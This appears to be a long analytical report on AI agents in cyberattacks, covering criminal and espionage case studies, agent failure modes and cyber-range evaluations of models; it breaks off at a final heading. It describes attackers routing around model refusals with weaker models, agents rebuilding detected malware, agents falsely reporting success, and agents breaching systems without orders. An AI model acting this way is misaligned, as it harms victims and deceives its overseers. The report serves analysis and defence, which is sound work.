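In October, an attacker broke into user accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform. Its founder, Dax Raad, wrote that an autonomous model had been trying to attack the company's systems non-stop for 48 hours. According to Forlini, the attack affected 1.4 percent of users, and some lost as much as $1,700. As the victim, OpenCode could observe how long the attack lasted and how it behaved but could not directly observe the person behind it, and ordinary attack software can also run for 48 hours.

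The table compares these attacks, and the credential theft that Google described in September, on the four measures of autonomy.

| Case | Share of work that AI did | Human decisions after launch | Time without a person | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | All of finding and exploiting flaws; later stages unclear | None up to entry; unclear afterwards | Ran continuously; duration unclear | Probably the operator, at least by country |
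| 1,200 websites | Almost all of the break-ins | None reported | Probably overnight; about 23 hours per successful break-in | The operator, at least by country and type of site |
| September credential theft | Most of the work after the first break-in | Setting up the agents after entry, in SiliconANGLE's account | Less than six hours | Unclear |
| JadePuffer | Most | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
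| OpenCode | Unclear | Unclear | Up to 48 hours, in the victim's account | Unclear |

The website campaign meets the first three measures for its break-ins. exploit_agent meets the first two up to entry, and probably the third, because it continuously watched for new fixes. The first is the only measure that the September theft and JadePuffer clearly meet, and OpenCode meets only the third, at best. There is no evidence in any of the five cases that agents chose a target without some direction from the operator, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people still set the targets.

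The main exception is the breach of Hugging Face in summer 2026, which no criminal ordered. OpenAI said its agents had acted in "unexpected" ways, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. On the fourth measure, the agents in that accident were more autonomous than those in any of the criminal attacks.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune that autonomous attacks were becoming more common, mainly because models had improved at coding and at using other software. Many attackers still keep people involved. In July, Axios reported that hackers were growing more comfortable with adding AI to their existing methods than with automating an attack from scratch. Google's analysts saw an intruder at an American aerospace organisation use the same platform that ran the website campaign. The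 platform could evidently run for a day unattended, but Riley reports that this intruder used it only to automate separate steps.

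## The case that one person overseeing many agents matters more than full autonomy

A person supervised the intrusion at the aerospace organisation, but according to the third position this makes little difference to the danger. Once agents do most of the work, one person can attack many organisations at the same time, and the few decisions left to that person hardly limit the harm. That could be true even if no one has ever run a fully unattended attack.

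The main evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 report. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI directly carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic says this matters because agents cut the cost of an attack but leave the likely gain about the same, so organisations that were once not worth robbing become profitable targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) had predicted this for organisations with old software and too few security staff, some of which may have assumed that nobody would bother to attack them.

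Others also expect the danger to come from people who work with AI. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts more volatility from "super-powered humans with AI assistants". In *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026), Robert McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at Trend Micro's business security division, TrendAI, calls AI "a teammate embedded in the operation itself".

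### When the last decisions limit an operator

Arithmetic seems to contradict this position. Suppose a thief without AI needs a full 40-hour week to rob one company. If agents do 90 percent of the work, the thief can rob ten companies a week, and at 99 percent the thief can rob 100. At 100 percent, the thief's time no longer sets a limit. Removing the last bit of human work therefore matters a great deal, unless something else limits the thief first.

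Work other than approving the agents' steps often limits how many companies a thief can rob. Suppose the thief spends half an hour per company on approvals, and four hours choosing the company and turning the stolen data into money. In a 40-hour week, the thief can rob about nine companies, and removing the approvals raises that only to ten. The half hour is the combined maximum length of the two timed reviews in the GTG-1002 campaign. The four hours are invented, but in Anthropic's 2026 cases, people were still heavily involved in both choosing targets and making money from the stolen data.

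The answer changes if agents take over those jobs too. In the JadePuffer attack, agents negotiated with the victim. A thief who only had to spend half an hour on approvals for each company could rob 80 companies a week. Removing the approvals would then matter a lot, provided enough vulnerable companies were left to rob. The third position therefore applies to operators who still have other work to do, and it could become less accurate as agents improve.

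One human decision can also cover many victims, and then the number of decisions hardly limits how many people are harmed. The clearest example is a theft by criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private.

### What people did in Anthropic's cases

One of these suspected affiliates broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then carried out the 34-hour theft of login tokens, in which agents did nearly all of the work. One approval before the break-in at the provider would have covered all of these victims. Separate approvals for each of the 40 or so organisations that lost tokens would not have slowed the affiliate much, because at ten minutes each they would have taken about seven of the 34 hours.

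The 34 hours cover only the copying of the tokens, not the earlier break-in or any attempt to make money afterwards, so the case does not show that agents did nearly all of a complete crime. But the operator may have needed to know very little. According to Anthropic, operators in such thefts often set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and left the agents to work out the details. Many of them may not have understood the victims' systems, and a person who lacks that understanding can approve a step but can't do much to check it.

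People played a larger part in GTG-10007, an espionage operation by a Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha. It targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and work inside networks among many other agents running in parallel. The agents kept records between sessions so they could resume a campaign where they had left off. People mostly developed the system and read its results. They stepped in once the agents' work, or a weak or stolen password, had provided access to a network, but AI still did much of the exploring.

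Joining only after a break-in saves an operator time. If one attempt in ten succeeds, as NorForge estimated for the campaign against 1,200 websites, the operator can ignore nine targets out of ten. The group also had thirteen agents collecting publicly available documents on a fixed schedule with nobody involved, and its research into software flaws continued while the operators were away.

GTG-10007 also complicates the finding that people still set the targets. The operators told the agents which sectors to survey, but each survey's findings added some targets to the next one without the operators' involvement. This applies to reconnaissance, though, and Anthropic does not report that the agents decided on their own whom to break into.

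Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says they ran the flaw-finding part of the operation, which makes them sound more independent than Anthropic's account does. They belonged to a team, and one had interned at a security company, so the case is weak evidence that two students could have managed 50 targets alone.

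In GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, agents worked at every stage, from preparing the attackers' software to copying out files. When a security product detected that software, agents rebuilt it. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mainly government, diplomatic and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It considers the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

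Anthropic describes the human role in GTG-20006 in two ways. According to the case study, the person mainly adjusted the agents' instructions when a process needed refining. According to the closing discussion, a person made each targeting decision. Both could be true, because picking a ministry takes less time than improving the instructions for dozens of tasks. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with no human involvement, so a person could closely supervise the choice of victims while part of the theft ran unattended.

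The group did serious harm under human supervision. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa and mail from at least eight organisations. Full autonomy would add little for this kind of operator, because a spy wants information from particular people and so has little reason to give up control over the choice of targets.

None of these three cases clearly shows one person running a whole campaign. GTG-20006 had more than one operator, GTG-10007 was a team, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were several people with their own systems. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, discusses Anthropic's broader observation that individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. A better example is GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist who worked alone in spring 2026 against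 European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers.

This activist used a lead program to manage agents that surveyed targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different models. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14, taking between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases that included records of party donors and members. The success rate was at least one in three, compared with roughly one in ten in the website campaign. The activist may have chosen weaker targets, but one person directing agents could evidently attack many targets without a low success rate.

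### The 44 agents in Japan

In October 2026, TrendAI reported on three servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations and left exposed. One held a freely available security-testing system that divided its work among 44 agents. The published evidence falls well short of showing that one person directed 44 agents through a series of complete thefts.

Investigators found that the system had tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses within a short period, at least 16 of them in Japan. They also found a report in the same format and an index of evidence for each organisation. TrendAI concluded that the platform had produced these files through a structured process, because an operator's own notes would have been less uniform. This is good evidence that software organised the testing. The Hacker News (2026) also lists the later stages that the system automates, including keeping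 access to a network and taking data out, but reports no theft by this operator.

TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) blurs this distinction. Its headline describes 44 agents automating attacks on Japanese organisations from reconnaissance to information theft. The software may well be able to do that, but the account reports only testing for the 19 organisations. The published accounts also don't establish how many people operated the system or what they approved.

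The other two servers make the comparison more awkward for anyone who equates more agents with more harm.

| Server | Role of AI | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| 44-agent system | Ran the testing process | Tests at 19 or more organisations; no reported theft |
| Campaign in August and September | Helped a person plan and build tools | Theft of land and business records, passwords and email data |
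| Campaigns from January to October | Helped an experienced operator write tools | At least six campaigns against exposed network equipment and servers |

A person led the only campaign in this comparison that resulted in theft. Trend Micro's report of 23 October 2026 stresses that AI's involvement varied widely, while attackers still got in through old systems and faulty settings. Three servers are too few to show which arrangement works best, and the 44-agent system had been active only briefly. But they do show that the number of agents is a poor measure of what an operator has achieved.

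Investigators have now found many more servers, about 1,000 in total since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Most of them hosted AI tools that searched for weaknesses and stole files containing system settings. One person can rent many machines, so there may be fewer operators than servers. Ken Sajo, an analyst quoted in the article, thinks AI attacks are still at an early stage and expects more sophisticated ones.

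### Whether Anthropic's cases are representative

Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and it states that they are not typical. The fact that AI carried out or coordinated most of them therefore does not indicate what share of all attacks works this way. A few real examples are still enough to show that a supervised operation can cause serious harm. Showing that one person overseeing many agents matters more than full autonomy would require some idea of how common each arrangement is and how much damage it does, and nobody has published such a comparison.

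Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models. An operator may phone a victim's employee, work by hand in another program or discuss targets with colleagues. Little of this would appear in Anthropic's records, so the company probably underestimates the human share of the work. It also misses attackers who never use Claude, so its cases cannot show whether other models allow the same division of labour.

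Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* ("Only six minutes to compromise") analyses 200 logs left by a Russian-speaking operator who ran a small network of hijacked computers alone with Google's Gemini between 19 March and 21 April 2026. The operator did only 11 percent of the work. The AI once helped move the system that controlled the hijacked computers to a new server in six minutes, and it suggested 59 improvements that the operator had not asked for. The 11 percent is close to Anthropic's estimate for people in the GTG-1002 campaign, although these logs, like Anthropic's data, could miss work the operator did elsewhere.

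Sophos saw a different division of labour from inside its customers' networks, so its evidence depends less on the records of any one model. *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Sophos found about a dozen agents developing and testing malicious software together, which cut weeks of repetitive manual work to days. The agents' operator later used the results to steal data and launch ransomware. The agents did the preparation, and the report attributes the attack itself to the operator. The operator still had plenty to do, but became more dangerous because preparation took so much less time.

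### Whether speed and numbers amount to harm

A fast operation may still need its operator, because ten minutes of good judgement can prevent a day of wasted work. We can't tell from the share of work that AI did, or from the hours it took, what would have happened without those ten minutes. The cases therefore can't settle the dispute over whether supervision is necessary or has become optional. The third position requires only that a little of a person's time can support a lot of work, whether or not the operation could do without that person.

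Attacking many targets quickly does not guarantee success. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to gain access to a Claude model before its release. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and none reached the model. The same person had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and sought at least $1.5 million for it.

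MalwareTech argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that people who expect a disaster from the sheer number of AI attacks may be overlooking how many attacks networks already survive. Automated software already makes hundreds of thousands of hacking attempts a day, and most of them catch only the easiest victims. In Coker's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (2026), Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, says that attackers' reliance on AI has led to many mistakes and that there is little evidence of greater sophistication.

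These objections work well against counts of attempts, such as the 19 organisations tested by the 44-agent system. They work less well against the theft of login tokens from 40 organisations, because the older software that MalwareTech describes generally stops after exploiting an easy opening, while the agents kept working inside unfamiliar systems. The attackers also do not need new techniques. Anthropic found no techniques in its cases that were new to defenders, yet in one case victims lost millions of payment card records.

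A harder problem for the third position is Anthropic's own conclusion that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. This supports the claim that an attack can do great harm without full autonomy, but it also suggests that having one person oversee many agents may not be the decisive change. A skilled intruder who closely directs AI against one valuable target could do more damage than someone who oversees a hundred mediocre attempts.

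The operator's attention is also limited. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The confirmed victims included universities and emergency services, and the stolen data included medical information, so one person did cause serious harm at this scale. But commercial models repeatedly refused the offensive work, and the weaker models the operator used instead made frequent mistakes. The agents also sometimes produced more information than one person could handle.

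The operator had told the agents not to bother the person in charge. The agents then skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged them outside the scope of the job. A brief human decision might have led to a more serious attack, so leaving the agents alone probably reduced the harm in this case. The operator would have been more dangerous with fewer interruptions to read and more time for the important ones.

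## How agents fail in the middle of an operation

How long an operator can leave agents alone depends on what goes wrong and whether the agents notice. Researchers and investigators have described several kinds of failure, some of which shorten an unattended run much more than others.

### False reports

Some of Claude's false reports in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025 were harder to check than others. An agent can test a password itself by trying to log in. But when an agent presents a public document as secret, the document is real, so only someone who knows what was already public can tell that it is worthless.

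A false report can also mislead people after the run that produced it has ended. The agents in that campaign wrote the files that operators used to resume work, and Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. An error in those files could have misled people who never saw the original output.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, measured how often agents falsely report success under controlled conditions. They told three systems which known flaw to exploit and asked for proof of success, such as the contents of a particular file. Each system attempted each of 20 tasks three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, OpenAI models from April and November 2025. The systems reported success in 132 of the 360 runs. The researchers read all the logs, accepted 69 of those claims and judged the other 63, nearly half, to be false.

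The researchers rejected an agent's proof if it came through a different weakness from the one they had named, though an intruder could use any weakness that works. The share of claims with no successful attack behind them was therefore probably below 48 percent. Even so, many agents treated an odd or incomplete response from the target as proof that the attack had worked.

*Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), a September study of security-testing agents, describes a related mistake. In several cases, the model treated a stage as complete when it had only worked out how to do it. Such errors may persist partly because the agent doing the work often also decides when the work is finished, a weakness that *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) identifies in current scaffolds. An agent that misunderstands something during the task can repeat the mistake when it judges the result.

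### Corrupted sessions and lost state

On long tasks, some agents lose information they already had. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (February 2026) examined the logs of 200 runs and found agents that discovered credentials during reconnaissance but no longer had them when they tried to break in. These agents either had to find the credentials again or failed to log in. Others completed individual stages but lost so much information from one stage to the next that they never completed a full attack.

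Models from late 2025 had similar trouble. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on networks that required taking over one machine to reach the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could get into the first machine but stalled when trying to move to the second, often because they made poor use of what they had found on the first or lost sight of the overall goal.

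An agent's record can also understate what it has achieved. As tasks grew longer, the agents in *Staying on the Attack Path* repeated stages they had already completed. They also doubted genuine results, rechecked them and raised false alarms. Researchers can spot these errors because a full log shows both the original finding and what the agent did next. An operator who reads only the agent's summary would probably miss them.

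An agent that seems to have forgotten a finding may still have it but fail to use it in a plan. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) studied an older system running Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and a newer one running Claude Opus 4.8. To test whether lost findings were holding the systems back, they gave each one a running record of what it had already explored. Neither achieved more with the record. In the stalled runs of the older system that they could review, the agents still had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a plan.

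### Irrelevant commands and failure to recover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions irrelevant commands without describing them, but Yu and colleagues give examples. In some of these, agents running GPT-4.1 tried to use a program the machine lacked or a function that did not exist. An error message exposes this kind of mistake immediately.

Other commands worked but did not advance the task. One GPT-4.1 agent began investigating repeated connection timeouts and never returned to its task. Another attributed the flaw to the wrong program and kept looking for that program's pages. In tests by Liu and colleagues, late-2025 models got stuck investigating machines that had no weakness. This is a serious problem on a real network, where many machines offer no easy way in.

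The evidence suggests that the label "irrelevant" is more than hindsight, even though reconnaissance always involves some wasted effort. Two researchers on Yu and colleagues' study separately labelled the same 60 failed runs and agreed closely about which agents had done irrelevant work (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed less about which agents had accepted bad evidence of success (0.64), so even experts with the whole log find a false success harder to recognise than aimless work.

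An agent that makes a simple error may also fail to recover from it. Liu and colleagues found that agents typically solved a hacking exercise on the first try or not at all, because they did not correct their mistakes or change strategy. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, a GPT-4.1 agent failed to edit a file, received an explicit warning not to repeat the edit, and later repeated it.

Lovelace and colleagues use the term "fixation" for a milder form of this, in which the agent keeps varying a failed tactic, for example by trying a new username, without changing its approach. A person typed in every command for their older system but was not allowed to choose or correct any. Nobody was therefore supervising it in any useful sense, although papers often describe such a system as having a human in the loop.

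### Conspicuous traces

An agent can succeed at every step and still expose the operation. Google found that exploit_agent gave up stealth for speed, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports the same of the other attack systems Google's analysts saw in autumn 2026. These systems leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Riley links this noise to letting agents act without restriction.

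Noisy activity matters more in espionage than in theft, but it can disrupt a session in either kind of operation if defenders notice the agent and close its access route.

Analysts may overestimate how noisy agents are, since they are more likely to find the noisy ones. The credential theft from the second quarter of 2026 was less conspicuous in at least one respect, because the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and so looked legitimate, as SiliconANGLE reports. Google expects agents to become stealthier as models improve.

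### Why a corrupted session is worse than a failed step

After an ordinary failed step, the agent gets an error message and its record correctly shows the failure, so it can take this into account in its next decision. In a corrupted session, the agent can make a sensible decision at every step and still make no progress, because its record is false.

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to rob a freight company and steals an administrator's password at step 40. The company changes the password a minute later, but the agent's record still lists it as valid. The agent tries it on a dozen servers and treats each refusal as a separate problem to work around. If nothing corrects the record, the agent wastes the remaining 60 steps, whereas a failed attempt to steal the password would have wasted only one. Each further attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the intrusion.

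The refusals give the agent the information it needs, since a dozen in a row suggest that the password no longer works. But to draw that conclusion, the agent must treat its own record as possibly wrong, which can also waste effort. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, some agents rechecked genuine results that they had already recorded correctly.

When several agents work together, one false report about a password can make the lead agent send all the others after servers they cannot enter. The operator may see dozens of busy agents and no error messages from the lead. A long unattended run is therefore weak evidence of success, because an agent can work just as long from a false record as from a true one.

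### The arithmetic of long tasks

The calculation for a 20-stage operation also applies to longer ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error makes the whole operation fail, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*.

| Number of steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
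| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The two agents' success rates on a single step differ by less than one percentage point, but over 100 steps the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds. The first has an even chance of completing about 69 steps and the second about 693, because cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a run roughly ten times as long.

Real agents do not follow this formula closely. *The Horizon Gap*, an August 2026 survey of research on long tasks, uses it as a baseline and finds that real runs depart from it in both directions.

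Agents that can correct their own errors do better than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent errs on 1 step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Only 1 step in 1,000 then leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. An agent that repairs half its errors would reach about 61 percent. An agent can repair only the errors that it notices and can still undo.

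Agents do worse if one error leads to others than if errors are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls one form of this self-conditioning: a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its record already contains some. Its experiments date from September 2025, and its main accuracy measure gives no credit for self-correction, so it probably understates what an agent can do when mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Horizon Gap* also cites evidence that coding agents show measurable signs of strain before they fail, which would not happen if their errors were truly independent.

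In Vending-Bench, a test from early 2025, models ran a simulated vending-machine business over very long periods. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into what the survey calls a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the model's working memory filling up.

Errors that cluster in this way can raise the overall success rate. If an agent makes ten errors across ten runs of 100 steps each, it is 99 percent reliable per step. About four of the runs will be error-free and succeed if the errors occur independently, compared with nine if all ten errors occur in the same run. Predicting how often an operation will succeed therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed as well as the per-step reliability.

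Restarting from the beginning also has limits. If an agent has an independent one-in-five chance on each attempt, three attempts give it a 49 percent chance of at least one success. But if it always succeeds on the same fifth of targets and always fails on the rest, it will still have succeeded on only 20 percent of targets after three attempts. Yu and colleagues saw some dependence between attempts when a GPT-5.1 agent attacked the wrong page in its second run at a task and attacked the same page again in its third.

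### Whether the failures are fading

Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, but both of their models came out in 2025, and the newer one brought only uneven improvements. Liu and colleagues mostly tested models from the second half of 2025, and the Safety Report's list of failures rests on research from before February 2026. These sources describe failures in detail, but they don't show how often the best current models fail in the same ways.

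The comparison by Lovelace and colleagues includes a more recent model and is the best controlled evidence that some failures are becoming less common. The system with Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three practice targets, two of which the Kimi K2.5 system never finished. The newer system also never lost access to earlier findings in the way the researchers had expected. But the two systems differed in almost everything, including the scaffold, and the newer model may have seen published solutions to the targets in training. The researchers also excluded runs that ended early because of a crash or a refusal by the model's provider, which is reasonable in a study of reasoning, though an attacker would have lost those runs.

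The failures may return on longer tasks. The developers of the newer system describe a run on a longer target where the planning agent kept surveying and never attacked. They blamed the way it kept dividing the work into smaller pieces, not a lack of memory.

Evidence from real operations, such as the credential theft of spring 2026 and the autumn campaign against 1,200 websites, also suggests that agents now recover better from simple errors. But investigators tend to publish the cases where agents made progress, and nobody knows how many other runs got stuck in a loop and were never discovered.

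Many exploits appeared after the PHP fixes of October 2026, and most did not work. This is the most recent evidence that failures persist. Markovic reports that Google's analysts complained of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". False reports were evidently still common a year after the GTG-1002 campaign.

It is less clear that agents were responsible. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an exploit and publish it untested, and neither Markovic nor Otto identifies the models or says whether they could test their exploits. An agent that tested each exploit and discarded the failures would not add to the number of broken ones. The broken exploits also don't show how many working ones there were. The researchers who quickly built working attacks on the print-management flaws had also used language models. An attacker may need only one working exploit, and the same technology can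 easily produce a few quickly along with many failures.

Failures that produce an error message or a clear refusal from the target therefore seem to limit unattended runs less than they did in 2025. There is much less evidence of progress when the target's response is ambiguous. Nobody appears to have repeated Yu and colleagues' audit with the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether nearly half of those models' claims would also fail.

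## What controlled tests show about unattended agents

In a controlled test, the testers start every attempt and keep the full log, so they know how many attempts failed and whether a person stepped in. Investigators of a real intrusion rarely know either. However, the test network is artificial and may be easier to attack than a real one.

### How a cyber range test works

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI also uses a cyber range to test whether a model can link dozens of steps across several machines.

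One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the agent a goal and a starting point inside the network. The agent then works without help until it reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget. Nobody defends the network. The range records detections, but they prompt no response and don't count against the agent.

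AISI usually gives each recent model ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, often a little shorter than a word. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Models keep making progress as they use more tokens, so some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

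### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished and got through 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview's average was 22, but that figure combines three complete attacks with seven that must have averaged only about 18 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

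Two months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* had concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. A success rate of three in ten is hardly reliable, so that conclusion still holds in a narrow sense. But the case for supervision also assumes that only people catch agents' errors, and no one was there to catch them in these tests. In the successful attempts, the agents either corrected their own mistakes or made none that mattered.

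With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent could plausibly succeed three times, so these results can't rank the two models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on various cyber tests. AISI's equal scores are consistent with that comparison and suggest that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than its publicity implied, but they don't suggest that the cyber range was any easier to complete.

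### Results for later models

AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the first although Anthropic had not released a new model. AISI later tested an early version of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic published the findings in that model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks.

| Model | Results published (2026) | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" |
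|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | By May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July | 8 of 10 |

Under the simple formula for long tasks, 3 successes in 10 correspond to about 96 percent reliability per step, and 8 in 10 to about 99.3 percent. The difference between 6 and 8 successes could easily be chance, and AISI judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview on this range.

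Kimi K3's single success matters because the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model. Anthropic could cut off the GTG-1002 group, but no provider can cut off an operator who runs a model on private machines. In a joint test, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Just before that test, AISI had estimated that the leading downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

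Success on one range does not guarantee success on another. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 never completed it, despite its 8 successes on the office network. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

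As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no range results for models newer than these. Its September post on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covers how often the model attacks without permission in simulations, which reflects its behaviour more than its skill. The best models of late 2026 may therefore do better than the results in the table.

### Ranges with some defences

AISI has also built a range called "Doing Life", which resembles "The Last Ones" but has basic protections. Every machine runs antivirus software, older and less secure communication protocols are disabled, and machines cryptographically sign their traffic to prevent tampering. No model had completed all 23 steps of the range by July 2026. Opus 5 reached step 22 in its best attempt, one further than Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, but it completed fewer steps on average than either.

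AISI counts this as further evidence that models can work through a small network with basic protections, as long as nobody responds to the attack. That reading is fairly generous, since no model finished the test. But an intruder who completes 22 of 23 steps in a real company may already have done serious harm, depending on what the last step is.

Neither range has defenders who react. CyScenarioBench, a set of tests by Irregular, comes closer, because its simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how alert they are. It also tests whether an agent can recover from a corrupted session. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges:

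| Model | Share of attempts solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.0% |

Opus 5 succeeded in about a third of these attempts, compared with 8 in 10 on "The Last Ones". The two tests differ in their tasks and budgets as well as their defences, so the defences may not explain the whole difference. Running the same test network with and without defenders would better show their effect.

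### How the laboratories classify their models

Developers also decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and their thresholds depend partly on how much human involvement the model needs. In Anthropic's two-tier system, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still needs human input to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run operations completely by itself, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its access. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2.

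The published tests behind that decision mostly measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws. In one test, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against part of an older Firefox browser without some of its usual protections, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The cyber section of the system card contains no cyber range results, so it does not show how much human input Mythos 5.1 would need in a long operation.

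A model reaches OpenAI's top threshold, called Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able to find and exploit such flaws "without a person guiding each step", which matches the first condition. This does not establish that Astra can run a whole operation, so the two companies' classifications are less contradictory than they appear.

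### Agents compared with people

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on the same capture-the-flag challenges. Their employer, the US research organisation RAND, had earlier given these challenges to novices and to more technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Participants could use the best chatbots of August 2025, but the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges and almost never solved them.

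The researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The person who ran the agents gave them little guidance and no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now do what was out of reach for non-experts in 2025. They think it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to attack many systems that lack current security updates, if they can't already.

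The people in the first study used 2025 models that answered questions, while the later agents ran on 2026 models that could act. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the person and how much from the better model. It also doesn't show how novices would do with these agents, because the researchers ran them.

The agents weren't completely unattended, since a person occasionally had to work around a process that had stopped responding. This required no hacking skill, but the run would have been lost if nobody had been watching. One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on a target, so at least one agent had an easier task than the human participants. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

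The study's challenges were too easy to separate the best agents. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because agents may soon complete every passive target, after which such tests can no longer measure improvement. They add that attack-only tests leave out any help AI may be giving defenders. Tests with defenders cost more and are harder to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, so a model could look weak because it faced an excellent team. AISI also plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges.

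### Whether the successes are genuine

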